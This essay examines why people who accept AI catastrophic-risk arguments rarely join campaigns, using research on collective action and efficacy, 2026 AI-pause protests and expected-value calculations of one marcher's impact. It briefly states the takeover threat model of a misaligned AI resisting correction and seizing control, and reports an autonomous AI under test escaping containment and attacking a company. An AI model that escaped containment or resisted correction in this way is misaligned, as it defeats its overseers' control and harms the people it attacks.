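# Recruiting and mobilising people who accept AI risk arguments but doubt their own impact

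## People who accept AI risk arguments and do not act

Mobilisation is the process by which people who agree with a movement's cause come to take part in action for it, though most never do. The social psychologist Bert Klandermans (2015) observes in *Collective Action* that even mass mobilisation rarely involves more than a few per cent of a population. Turnout is low even in campaigns against catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI), whose supporters believe that everyone's life may be at stake, including their own. Their marches draw hundreds of people, or occasionally perhaps a thousand. One common reason for staying at home is the belief that one more person would change nothing.

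These people accept roughly the following argument. A few companies are trying to build AI systems that exceed human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a system the goals its makers intend, or to check that it has them. A system with superior abilities and the wrong goals could gather resources, resist correction and leave people unable to take back control, and the result could be as bad as human extinction. Competition increases the danger, because a company or country that slows down for safety expects to lose ground to one that does not. A small example of lost control became public in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous AI under test had escaped a secure area and attacked the startup Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026).

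A sympathiser is a person who agrees with a movement's cause but has not acted for it. Most sympathisers of the AI risk campaigns are ordinary members of the public. Some are professionals, such as lawyers, civil servants, engineers and journalists, whose skills a campaign or a regulator could use. Others work at the AI companies. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page of an American protest in October 2026, collects their public statements from the month before. Evan Hubinger, who heads a safety-testing team at the developer Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Leo Gao, a safety researcher with five years at OpenAI, thinks that AI "might kill everyone". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

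Hubinger and Gao have both spoken in public, and a safety researcher may well regard the research as a contribution, so it would be unfair to call them inactive. But their position shows that accepting the argument settles very little about what to do next. Someone at an AI company who accepts it can either resign or stay, and a great many people outside the companies accept it and carry on as before.

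### What the polls measure

Large majorities want governments to regulate AI. In a Gallup poll of October 2025, 80% of Americans favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed the development of AI capabilities. In Britain, 89% of people want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, and only 15% think there is enough regulation now. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, reports that concern about loss of control over AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, which seems hard to reconcile with this support for regulation.

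Much of the conflict comes from differences in what people were asked. Gallup asked about a policy that combined safety with data security, so someone who dislikes what companies do with personal data but has never thought about losing control of AI would be counted in the 80%. Seismic's 36% covers only people who worried about losing control of AI. In the same research, 70% wanted humans kept in control of decisions. These two findings are compatible, because a person can want a human doctor to sign off on a diagnosis without expecting humans to lose control of AI altogether.

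Gallup polled Americans, while Seismic combined five countries, so the apparent fall over two years is reliable only if both surveys used the same question and comparable samples. Neither figure covers September 2026, when Coxon's resignation put extinction risk in the news. Within days, tens of thousands of people had signed up with PauseAI UK, the British branch of a group that wants a pause in AI development (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). The 80% figure is surely too high an estimate of how many people accept something like the argument above. The 36% figure is a closer measure, though it may well be too low by December 2026.

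None of these numbers measures salience, which is how important an issue is to a person compared with other issues. Someone can sincerely tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules, but vote, donate and complain about housing costs instead. The best available hint about salience comes from Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, human extinction came last with 14. A ranking of worries is also a poor guide to what people will act on. Job loss scored only 58, although Seismic found it to be the second most widespread worry about AI.

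People's behaviour fits this picture. Over 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres in 2026, mostly over water, electricity bills and noise, and a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. In February that year, a march against the dangers of advanced AI drew about 300 people in a city of nine million. Signing a petition takes far less effort than marching, which makes the data centre campaign look stronger in this comparison, but the town also has far fewer people than the city.

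Ordinary rates of participation are a useful yardstick. Klandermans cites European Social Survey figures for 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, when 6–7% of people had joined a lawful demonstration on any subject in the past twelve months and 25–26% had signed a petition. Over a quarter of the participants in Social Change Lab's trial signed a real petition for AI regulation at the end, which is about the share of Europeans who sign any petition in a year. But the participants had just spent time reading about AI and had the petition in front of them, and few people are in that position outside a study.

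### The collective action problem

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic explanation of why people who want something fail to work for it. The book is about collective goods, which are available to everybody once they are available to anybody. Klandermans gives a law against discrimination and measures against pollution as examples. An international treaty that prevented an AI catastrophe would be an extreme example. It would protect the people who marched for it, the people who did nothing and the executives who lobbied against it. Olson argued that a rational person leaves the work to others because they enjoy the good either way, which is usually called free riding.

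A little arithmetic shows how strong the argument is on its own terms. Let *v* be what the good is worth to a person, *p* the amount by which that person's participation raises the chance of getting it, and *c* the cost of taking part. Self-interest favours taking part only if

*p* × *v* > *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty is worth £100,000 to someone and that joining a march raises the chance of a treaty by one in ten million. The expected gain from marching is one penny, and marching takes a Saturday and a train fare. If a speaker then convinces this person that the treaty is a matter of life and death, and so worth £10 million to them, the expected gain rises only to £1. A campaign can therefore fully convince people of the danger and still get none of them to march, because raising the value they place on a treaty does very little while their chance of affecting the outcome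 is so small.

The result of this example depends on the value of *p*, which is invented. It also depends on *v*, which covers only the benefit to the person deciding. Someone who also cares about strangers has to multiply by the number of strangers, and a few billion of them can easily reverse the result. Olson's logic applies to self-interested people, but many people who worry about human extinction are not worried mainly about themselves.

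The logic also fails to distinguish two beliefs that a recruiter would want to tell apart. One person may stay at home because they believe enough others will go for the campaign to succeed anyway. Another may stay at home because they believe the campaign will fail whoever goes. In both cases *p* is close to zero and the person does not come. But only the first is free riding, so it would be a mistake to reproach the second for leaving the work to others.

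Olson's own solution was the selective incentive, a benefit that only participants receive or a penalty that only those who stay away face. With a selective incentive *s*, the condition becomes *p* × *v* + *s* > *c*, which a large enough *s* can satisfy alone. Klandermans mentions bands, T-shirts, train tickets to the demonstration, and friends who will blame a person for not coming. Opponents and circumstances can also raise *c*. For example, an AI company's employee who protests against it risks their salary, unlike a member of the public.

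Social movement researchers took up Olson's argument but soon found that it explains very well why people do not take part and rather poorly why anyone does. His solution is also incomplete, as the sociologist Pamela Oliver pointed out in 1980, because somebody has to pay for the bands and the train tickets, and collecting that money from supporters is itself a collective action problem. The most important criticism for recruitment is that Olson's actors decide in isolation, whereas real people talk it over with friends, feel solidarity with a group and keep promises that others will hold them to.

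Oliver later found that committed activists know they are giving most sympathisers a free ride and do the work anyway, often because they think nobody else will. The same belief keeps many other people from acting, and a theory in which everyone responds to the same calculation in the same way cannot explain both responses. Olson is best read as describing what happens when nobody intervenes, and the practical question is where in the process an intervention would help.

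### Four steps from agreement to action

The standard answer to that question comes from Klandermans and Oegema's 1987 study of a mass demonstration by the Dutch peace movement. They found that a person has to go through four steps to participate. The person has to sympathise with the movement, be the target of a mobilisation attempt, be motivated to take part, and overcome any barriers to doing so. Failure at any step is enough to keep someone at home.

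People can accept the AI risk argument without sympathising with a group that campaigns on it, because sympathy also requires agreeing with the group's goals and methods. Mercea, Gonzalez Santos and Hoffmann (2025), in *Actual, Potential, and Non-Participants*, note that people who reject either the goals or the methods of a movement are poor prospects even when organisers approach them directly. For example, a person may accept every premise of the risk argument but not sympathise with a group that marches for a pause, because they think a pause is the wrong remedy. They may believe that China would not observe it, or that safety research needs advanced models to work on. Another person may want a pause but find marches embarrassing.

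People inside a movement most easily overlook the step of asking sympathisers to take part, because they hear about every event themselves. To ask, organisers need to know where sympathisers are and have a way to reach them. Klandermans describes two ways to gain that access. Organisers can use the networks of existing bodies such as churches, unions and parties, which is quick but leaves them dependent on leaders with their own agenda. They can also recruit activists and build their own network, which is slower but more dependable.

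Doubt about one's own impact belongs mainly to the motivation step, when a person weighs the drawbacks of acting against the benefits, including the approval of friends, and forms some idea of whether the action can succeed. The last step involves everyday barriers. Mercea and colleagues give the example of caring for dependent relatives, but a work shift, illness or a long journey could also stop someone from acting.

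Each step applies only to the people left after the previous one, so the share of the public that turns up is the product of four fractions. Suppose, for illustration, that half the public sympathises, a tenth of those receive a request, a fifth of those feel motivated and half of those are free to come. The turnout is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or half of one per cent. Doubling any fraction doubles the turnout if the others stay the same. But no campaign can raise sympathy from a half to much more than, say, two thirds, whereas doubling the number of people who receive a request may take only a better mailing list and some telephone calls. Effort should go where the fraction is small and can be raised. The fractions are not independent, though, because an organiser who doubles the number of requests will usually do so by reaching less committed people, which lowers the motivated share.

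Klandermans and Oegema concluded that different steps need different practical work and different theories. Later evidence mostly supports them. Mercea and colleagues summarise surveys that followed the same people before and after big Belgian rallies. These surveys found that anger and a sense of personal effectiveness helped to bring people into the pool of potential protesters, while ties to friends and organisations and confidence in what the group could achieve were associated with willingness to take part in a particular protest.

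Evidence of this kind is scarce because researchers usually interview people at demonstrations, who have by definition passed all four steps. *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (2017), a study of a national climate demonstration, notes that few studies compare participants with non-participants, because it is hard to organise surveys both before and after an event.

Mercea and colleagues avoid the problem by using general population surveys in Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom. They compare people who have protested, people who would consider it and people who would not. Some characteristics rise steadily across the three groups. Others distinguish the unwilling from everybody else but do not distinguish people who would consider protesting from people who have protested. If that is right, a campaign should not expect that strengthening whatever made someone willing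 to protest will be enough to make that person come. Because the data come from a single point in time, they cannot show whether a characteristic led someone to protest or developed through protesting.

### The campaigns at the end of 2026

In June 2025, Social Change Lab wrote in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, that no movement was holding AI to account. It argued that movements need shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a story to tell, resources and a political opening, and that AI was short of nearly all of these. By autumn 2026, trigger events had occurred, and there were campaigns that they could strengthen.

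PauseAI is the best-known group. It wants to halt the development of artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) until effective regulation is in place, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. Two people took part in PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people on a march past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives the same estimate for the peak, and reports that Pull the Plug, another organiser, put the total for the whole day at 500.

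The next big London march, on 21 November, went from the BBC to Downing Street and called for an international treaty. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas city newspaper CiudadCCS, puts attendance at about a thousand. Mills (2026) gives the same figure in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* and reports that PauseAI called the march its largest. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026), a report from London by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives only "hundreds". None of these is an independent count, and a fair estimate is several hundred to a thousand. A week earlier the French branch, Pause IA, had called a march in Paris from the American embassy to the Chinese one, also for a treaty (Boero 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*). PauseAI US, a separate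 organisation, campaigns for a pause in the United States.

Pull the Plug has a wider set of complaints, including surveillance, misinformation, copyright and the environmental impact of data centres. It objects to leaving decisions about AI to governments and technology companies alone, and its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for democratic oversight and regulation. After the February march, the organising coalition asked the British government for binding citizens' assemblies on AI and a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). Pull the Plug marched again on 5 December, this time with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Mills reports hundreds of demonstrators.

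American campaigns have spread their supporters more thinly. Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched in August 2026, organised the Freeze AI walkout of 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set limits. Its eighteen partner organisations included National Nurses United and two groups that campaign on AI itself, Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race. Actions took place in 50 cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). If every site had drawn the same number, the national total would have been about 1,200. A month earlier, Stop the AI Race had drawn about two dozen people to its own rally outside a software industry conference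 in the same city, as Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. Irreplaceable cites as its model the nuclear freeze rally of June 1982, which brought a million people to Central Park.

ControlAI asks members of parliament to back AI safety measures in public rather than mobilising crowds, so it has no turnout to report. At the other extreme are the Ban RSI protests, named after recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones. Elliot Callender, 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 2 December. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the problem is and how open they are to drastic measures. So the gap between belief and action exists throughout the movement itself.

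A rough calculation suggests that the British campaign loses more people before they sign up than between signing up and marching. If Seismic's 36% holds for the United Kingdom's 55 million or so adults, about 20 million of them worry about losing control of AI. PauseAI UK's "tens of thousands" of September sign-ups might be 50,000, or one in 400 of those worried adults. A thousand marchers would be one in 50 of the people who signed up, even if every marcher came from that list. Both ratios are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because not all of the 20 million want a pause and many of those who signed up live a long way from London. Signing up is free and takes a minute, so practical barriers can hardly explain the larger loss at that stage. Some of the other 399 in every 400 never received a request, and others saw one but thought that their name would make no difference.

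## What exactly people doubt about their impact

Someone who says that joining an AI campaign "wouldn't make any difference" may doubt that they have the ability to help, that this kind of action works, that the campaign is likely to win, or that it needs one more person. They may even suspect that campaigning makes matters worse. An answer to one of these doubts often doesn't address another, so an organiser needs to know which one a person has.

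| Doubt | What a person worried about AI might say | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| I cannot do this (low self-efficacy) | "I wouldn't know what to say to my MP." | Instructions, practice, or someone to go with |
| The act has no effect | "Ministers never read petitions." | A case in which that kind of act changed a decision, or a better act |
| The group cannot win (low group efficacy) | "A few thousand people can't beat the richest companies in the world." | Wins against opponents of similar strength, and a believable route from protest to law |
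| The group does not need me (low participative efficacy) | "They'll get their treaty or they won't, whether I turn up or not." | A task that nobody else will do, or a target that the person helps to reach |
| The action may do harm | "Marches will turn AI safety into a party-political fight." | Evidence about backlash, or a form of action without that risk |

News of rapid growth can ease one doubt while strengthening another. When tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK in September 2026, this encouraged people who had thought the campaign was too small to win, but it also gave those who had thought the campaign could manage without them more reason to think so.

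Psychologists call nearly all of these beliefs "efficacy", which makes them harder to keep apart. Albert Bandura, whose theory of self-efficacy most of this research draws on, used the word mainly for a person's ability to perform an action. *Coaching for a Sustainability Transition*, a paper on student environmental projects, notes that other psychologists use it for the ability to reach an aim, such as changing a university's policy. A lawyer may be sure that she can write a good letter to a minister but just as sure that the minister will ignore it. *What motivates people to defend science*, a study of the 2017 March for Science, avoids the confusion by using "response efficacy" for the belief that a particular action works.

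Whether an action works also depends on its purpose. *A fight against all odds?* (Dono, Ayanian and Tausch, 2025) separates the belief that protest can win its political demands from the belief that it can build a stronger movement. A sympathiser may be right that a march of a thousand people will not change the prime minister's mind, but wrong that it achieves nothing, since some of the marchers may bring friends to the next one. The paper cites research from authoritarian countries, where governments are unlikely to give in to protesters. There, people's willingness to act was unrelated to how likely they thought political success was. Their beliefs about strengthening the movement and about their own contribution mattered more.

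### Believing in the group and believing that it needs you

People who are more confident that their group can succeed (group efficacy) are more likely to act, although Olson's account implies they should be more inclined to free ride. Most explanations of this paradox add other motives, such as anger or identification with the group. Van Zomeren, Saguy and Schellhaas (2013), in *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts*, offered an explanation that needs only beliefs about efficacy. They proposed that people also hold a belief about whether their own actions will make a difference to the collective effort, which they called participative efficacy.

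The questions measure whether people believe that they can, as individuals, make an important contribution to what their group achieves through joint action. In three correlational studies, with different samples and contexts, this belief accounted for differences in people's collective action that the other beliefs did not.

Suppose someone thinks a treaty campaign has a 60% chance of success whether or not they join. Their group efficacy is fairly high, but their participative efficacy is zero, and Olson's argument applies in full. If they instead think the campaign has no chance even with their help, they must also think it has no chance without them, so their participative efficacy is again zero. Believing that one adds to a group's chances therefore requires some confidence in the group, but no amount of confidence is sufficient. This partly explains the paradox, because people who have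 given up on the group will score low on both beliefs and not take part.

People are unlikely to answer such questions in probabilities, though. If they did, nearly everyone in a large movement would choose the bottom of the scale. A person who agrees that they can make an important contribution may mean only that they would do their fair share and do it well. Participation could also cause belief in one's impact, since someone who has given up twenty Saturdays to a campaign has a strong motive to believe that this made a difference. Experiments by Dono and colleagues give modest support to the idea that the belief leads to participation. News articles about the success of climate protest raised willingness to protest lawfully only indirectly, in one experiment by making people feel that their own contribution was more valuable and in the other by raising their expectation that the movement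 would be strengthened.

The social psychologist Norbert Kerr studied much the same belief in laboratory games called social dilemmas, in which each person gains by holding back but everyone gains if enough people contribute. Kerr and Bruun found in experiments in 1983 that people tried less hard when the group could do without their effort. Weaker members slackened when the group's score was that of its best performer, and stronger members slackened when it was that of its worst.

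Kerr's review *Does My Contribution Really Matter?* (1996) also reports that people in bigger groups felt their contribution mattered less, even when the experimenter had designed the game so that it mattered just as much. This should worry organisers of large campaigns. Part of this feeling of insignificance may be a mistake that organisers can correct. Eight people who meet to lobby one MP may each feel more necessary than eight people on a national mailing list, even if both groups write the same letters.

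### How strongly these beliefs predict action

The largest body of evidence concerns confidence in the group and its methods. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, combined 182 effects of perceived injustice, identity and efficacy on protest. Fifty-three of these, from 12,758 people, concerned efficacy, and their average correlation was .34. Squaring that figure shows that efficacy accounts for about 12% of the differences between people. The correlations for injustice (.35) and identity (.38) were similar. These are respectable results for psychological predictors, but each predictor leaves most of the variation in who acts unexplained.

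The figure also somewhat overstates the link with behaviour, because many of the studies measured what people intended to do. For actual behaviour, including people's own reports of what they had done, the average correlations for the three predictors ranged from .21 to .30, so each accounted for roughly 4–9% of the differences in behaviour. The average correlation for efficacy was .36 both in studies that allowed causal conclusions and in studies that did not, so confidence is probably not just a by-product of having acted.

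Two typical questions in these studies were whether an action would make the government more likely to change its plans and whether "together we can change" the problem. Neither measures whether respondents think the group needs them. The 2008 result is therefore good evidence that people act less when they doubt the action or the group, but almost no evidence about participative efficacy.

Van Zomeren and colleagues also found that efficacy mattered more when a grievance came from a particular event or decision, such as plans for a wind farm next door (.39), than when it was part of the structure of society, such as racial discrimination (.25). A few companies' decision to build a dangerous technology looks more like the first kind, so efficacy might matter more for AI than it does on average. But the difference was no longer quite statistically significant once the analysis took account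 of the type of study.

Surveys in Chile and Italy suggest that doubting an action's effectiveness is separate from doubting the group's ability to bring about change. In *From who we are to what we are willing to do*, Lucarini, Cocco and colleagues (2025) surveyed 587 Chilean students in 2012, during large student protests, and 438 people in Italy. On a seven-point scale, the Chileans rated their group's ability to bring about change at 5.64 on average, but the effectiveness of lawful action at only 3.60. In Italy the averages were 5.52 and 3.82. The correlation between the two beliefs was below .3 in both countries. Many respondents believed their group could bring about change but had little faith in lawful action, such as demonstrations, as a way to do it. A recruiter who tells such a person that people can succeed together does not address their doubt about the method.

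Both beliefs predicted willingness to take lawful action when the researchers considered them together. A one-point rise in group efficacy was associated with a rise in willingness of .43 points in Chile and .13 in Italy. The Chilean figure may be much larger because protests were happening around the students at the time. A general sense of control over one's own life (for example, "My life is determined by my own actions") had no clear relation to willingness in either country, so the sympathisers who stay at home are probably not just people who feel helpless in general. Self-efficacy could still matter, because a person can run their own life competently and have no idea how to speak to a journalist.

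People who are already active differ from people who are not in what predicts their willingness to act. *A unique motivational profile for activists?* (Pliskin, Wermser and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 407 activists and 398 sympathisers during the American protests of 2015 against racist policing. Among the sympathisers, identification with the activists and group efficacy both predicted willingness to act, but having activist friends who invited them did not reliably predict it (a standardised coefficient of .07, against .23 among the activists). Invitations may still work on sympathisers, because those surveyed had hardly any activist friends, which makes an effect harder to detect.

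The same researchers also surveyed 99 Jewish Israeli activists against the occupation of the Palestinian territories, most of them with years of experience. These activists rated their group's efficacy at 3.43 out of 7, lower than the American sympathisers' 4.22. Yet their willingness to act was 5.26, about twice the sympathisers' 2.60, and it was unrelated to how effective they thought the group was. People can evidently keep going for years without much hope of winning. If that is common, an organiser who stopped asking long ago whether the campaign will succeed may badly underestimate how much the question troubles a newcomer.

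Some people may not need to believe in success even at the start. *Axiological-Identitary Collective Action Model (AICAM)* tested a model of protest that includes moral obligation, a felt duty to act. In this model, efficacy had no direct effect on the intention to join unconventional protests. Someone who marches because they would otherwise feel ashamed in front of their children has not estimated their impact and would probably consider such an estimate irrelevant.

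### Worry about nuclear war in the 1980s

The fear of nuclear war is the closest precedent for this combination of widespread agreement and very little action. In the early 1980s, large majorities of Americans told pollsters they supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the research in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987) and found that the typical adult expected a nuclear war to be terrible and did not expect to survive one, but seldom worried about it and did nothing to prevent it.

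Anti-nuclear activists thought about nuclear war more often than this typical person, pictured it more vividly, and had more confidence that citizens, including themselves, could influence governments. Tyler and McGraw's *The Threat of Nuclear War* (1983) also compared activists with survivalists, who stocked shelters and learned to live off the land. Both groups took the danger seriously, but survivalists prepared for a war because they thought people could survive it, while activists campaigned because they thought people could prevent it.

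The nuclear research is mixed. Fox and Schofield (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) and Fox-Cardamone, Hinkle and Hogue (2000) all studied anti-nuclear action and did not find that people were more willing to act when they thought action was likely to succeed. Comparisons between activists and other people are also hard to interpret because activism changes people. Pliskin and colleagues mention interviews with anti-road protesters who felt more powerful after protesting because of the shared experience of taking part, not because of any perceived success. Some of the anti-nuclear activists' greater confidence may have developed in the same way.

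The difference in how vivid the two dangers are may be the more troubling part of the precedent for AI campaigns. People in 1983 had seen photographs of Hiroshima, but no such photographs exist of an AI takeover, which may be partly why human extinction came last in Social Change Lab's trial. Sympathisers who rarely think about the danger have not yet considered whether they can affect it.

### Fatalism

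Fatalism about AI is the belief that nobody can stop its development. It goes further than doubting a particular group such as PauseAI, because a fatalist thinks no group could succeed, however large or well run. *Efficacy and Action* (Anspach and Draguljić, 2025) treats it as firmly established that people who believe their actions influence outcomes are more likely to join social mobilisation. Fatalists should therefore be among the hardest sympathisers to recruit.

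People who think change is impossible may also be unmoved by the usual encouragement. Science Trends' *The Role Of Hope In Promoting Participation In Collective Action* describes three experiments on whether group efficacy still motivates such people, the first of which measured 103 Israelis' hope for peace. The published paper, Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren's *Yes We Can?* (2018), reports that belief in the group's efficacy predicted willingness to act only when hope was high. If the same holds for AI, telling fatalists that the movement is strong will do very little until they accept that somebody could in principle slow AI down.

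There are decent grounds for thinking AI development can be slowed. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, listed technologies that societies have held back, including human cloning, geoengineering and, in many countries, nuclear power. Nobody expected to win a war or earn a trillion dollars by cloning people, but nuclear power had real economic value, and fatalists have to explain why so many countries built less of it than they could have. The case for fatalism also looks stronger than it is when people talk only about stopping AI. A two-year delay would fall well short of that, but it could still be very valuable if safety researchers used the time well.

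Campaigners often reply that fatalism is self-fulfilling, because people who believe AI is unstoppable do nothing, and so nobody stops it. Whether this is true depends on how many fatalists there are, how many of them would otherwise act, and how many active supporters the campaign needs to win. On a rough estimate, 20 million British adults worry about losing control of AI. Suppose that half of them are fatalists who do nothing, and that one in a hundred of the 20 million would campaign if they thought AI could be stopped. The campaign then has 100,000 active supporters instead of 200,000. If it needs 150,000 to win, fatalism has caused the defeat that the fatalists predicted. If it needs 50,000, it wins without the fatalists, and if it needs a million, it would lose even with their help.

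The assumption that one in a hundred would act is generous. London's largest march on AI drew about a thousand people. If half the worried public are fatalists, the march would have drawn about two thousand had they all given up their fatalism. Most former fatalists would still stay at home, for the same reasons as everyone else. The claim that fatalism is a self-fulfilling prophecy therefore looks weak for the general public in 2026.

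Fatalism is much stronger as a claim about the few people who run AI companies and governments. Each company may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, and carry on only because it expects them not to. In that case, the belief that nobody will stop is self-fulfilling, and a treaty with good inspections could make it false. But if even one important company or country would carry on regardless, for profit or military advantage, the belief is accurate. People who disagree about fatalism are often disagreeing about which of these situations the world is in, and polling the public can't settle that.

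Research on radical protest suggests that it would be a mistake to assume someone on hunger strike outside an AI company has given up hope. Lucarini and colleagues found that the belief that violent protest works was by far the best predictor of willingness to use it in both countries they studied. *‘Nothing to lose or a world to win’* likewise argues that people who join confrontational protest have to see it as legitimate and as a significant contribution to the group's goals. However, Lucarini and colleagues also discuss earlier findings that people may turn to radical action when they see little chance of improvement and feel they have nothing to lose.

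### Whether public campaigns do harm

Some people who work on AI safety avoid mass campaigns because they expect them to backfire. They think that *p* is negative in the condition for taking part, *p* × *v* > *c*. Reducing the cost, *c*, won't persuade them to join, and convincing them that the danger is greater makes them less willing, because it raises the value of what they think the campaign is putting at risk. They would be especially useful to a campaign, since they know the subject and often know the decision-makers.

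One of their worries is polarisation. AI safety currently has support across party lines, as it must if 80% of Americans favour rules. If voters come to associate it with one party, the other may oppose it on principle, as happened with climate change in the United States. The 2026 campaigns give some grounds for concern, because Irreplaceable and Pull the Plug both work with climate activists. Polarisation is especially dangerous for a campaign that wants a treaty, because American ratification takes two-thirds of the Senate, and neither party normally has that many votes.

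Others object to the demands. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that safety researchers need advanced models to study, that progress could leap forward when a pause ended, and that development would meanwhile move to less careful developers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was more sympathetic in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He would have welcomed a strict worldwide pause but was unsure whether a partial one would help. PauseAI can fairly answer that it asks for an international treaty, not a partial pause. But a campaign cannot control what law results from its pressure, and legislators who want to look responsive may well pass a weaker one.

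The remaining worry is loss of access. Safety researchers at AI companies, and outsiders who advise those companies, depend on executives' goodwill and could lose it if protesters call those executives reckless. Grace's 2022 essay gives a good reply to part of this worry: if companies would punish people for asking them to slow down, that is a practical risk to weigh, but it does not make the request an act of bad faith. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, argued in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023) that outside pressure complements inside work because it changes what insiders can ask for without sounding extreme. This division of labour is sensible as long as executives distinguish between the two groups, which they may not do.

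PauseAI says in its FAQ that most people support peaceful protest and that protest backfires only when it is violent. The first claim is plausible, but the second is too strong. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff report experiments in which extreme tactics, including blocking traffic, reduced support for the movement that used them. However, Ostarek and colleagues (2024) tracked British opinion before and after Just Stop Oil blockaded the M25 motorway, and found that people who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation with the same broad cause. A disruptive group may therefore damage its own reputation while increasing support for moderate groups that share its cause.

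This evidence gives little reason to fear a lawful march or a letter to an MP. The polarisation argument is harder to dismiss because it concerns the effects on coalition-building over ten years, not people's feelings about a protest a week later. A sympathiser who finds it convincing still has options without crowds, such as ControlAI's work with members of parliament. Anyone who rejects those too probably has some other doubt.

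### When doubt is an excuse

The doubt people state is not always their real reason for not acting. A commenter in *why do we refuse to take action claiming our impact would be*, a LessWrong forum discussion, wrote that "It wouldn't matter" is easier to defend in company than admitting that one values one's comfort more. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland tested this possibility in a 1997 paper on how people justify holding back in social dilemmas. They argued that people who keep their money play down the difference it could have made. People's belief in their own efficacy would then correlate with action even if it had no effect on anyone's decision.

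Asking people why they do or don't act is a limited way to learn their actual reasons. In *Reasons for cooperation and defection in real-world social dilemmas*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2014) asked 929 people whether they did things like giving blood and saving energy, then collected their reasons both in their own words and from a prepared list. Using both methods is better than using a list alone, since a list may suggest a respectable reason that someone had never considered. But people can also write down an excuse in their own words, and may sincerely believe it.

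A better test uses the fact that *p* and *c* are separate quantities. The distance to a march has no bearing on whether marches influence governments. So a researcher could tell a random half of a group of sympathisers that the next march is in their own town, tell the rest that it is 200 miles away, and then ask everyone how much difference one more marcher would make. If the people facing the long journey gave lower answers, at least some of their doubt would be an excuse. A researcher could also ask people to rate their possible contribution before and after hearing what it involves. A much lower second rating would suggest the same thing, because they would have learned nothing new about politics in between.

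How people act in other areas is a weaker clue to what they doubt. Someone who votes in every general election and recycles every bottle does not usually act as if one contribution in millions is worthless. But they may vote from habit or duty, and they may reasonably think that elections have more effect than marches.

An organiser can get some idea of what is behind a person's doubt by asking them to do something smaller. If someone says that marching is pointless but happily spends two minutes writing to their MP, they were objecting either to the march itself or to giving up a Saturday. If they refuse the two minutes as well, their doubt may be sincere, or they may not care very much, in which case arguing about the impact of marches is unlikely to help.

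## Estimating what one more person adds

Some sympathisers who say that one more marcher changes nothing mean exactly that, and they may be right. It depends mostly on how close the campaign is to winning and how well anyone can predict its size. The usual formula is

expected value of taking part = pivotal probability × value of success − cost.

Pivotal probability is the chance that one more contribution tips a collective outcome from failure to success. It serves as *p* in Olson's condition for taking part, but is defined precisely enough to be estimated.

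### A march that needs 100,000 people

Suppose a government will sign an AI treaty if at least 100,000 people march for it, and will refuse if fewer do. Someone deciding whether to go thinks that the turnout without them is equally likely to be any number from 50,000 to 150,000. They tip the outcome only if exactly 99,999 other people march. That is one possibility in about 100,000, so the pivotal probability is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that the treaty would cut the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. Joining the march then cuts the chance of extinction by

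1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,000.

With 8 billion people alive, that is worth 80 lives in expectation. The marcher will almost certainly save nobody, but has a very small chance of tipping a decision worth 8 million expected lives. All of these inputs are assumptions. No government has said how many marchers would change its mind, and nobody has measured how a treaty would affect the risk.

By the same figures, a self-interested person has no reason to go. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, an economics paper. At that value, the treaty is worth $10,000 to each person it protects, since it removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. But marching for it is worth only ten cents to the marcher, who has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing it about. Counting the benefit to a partner and two children raises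 this to 40 cents.

The result is very different for someone who counts everyone's lives. If the day costs them $100 in fares and lost time, going is worthwhile as long as they would pay $1.25 to save a stranger's life. Even if the treaty did a thousand times less good, the cost would be $1,250 per life, compared with about $5,000 for the best health charities.

### When the turnout is predictable

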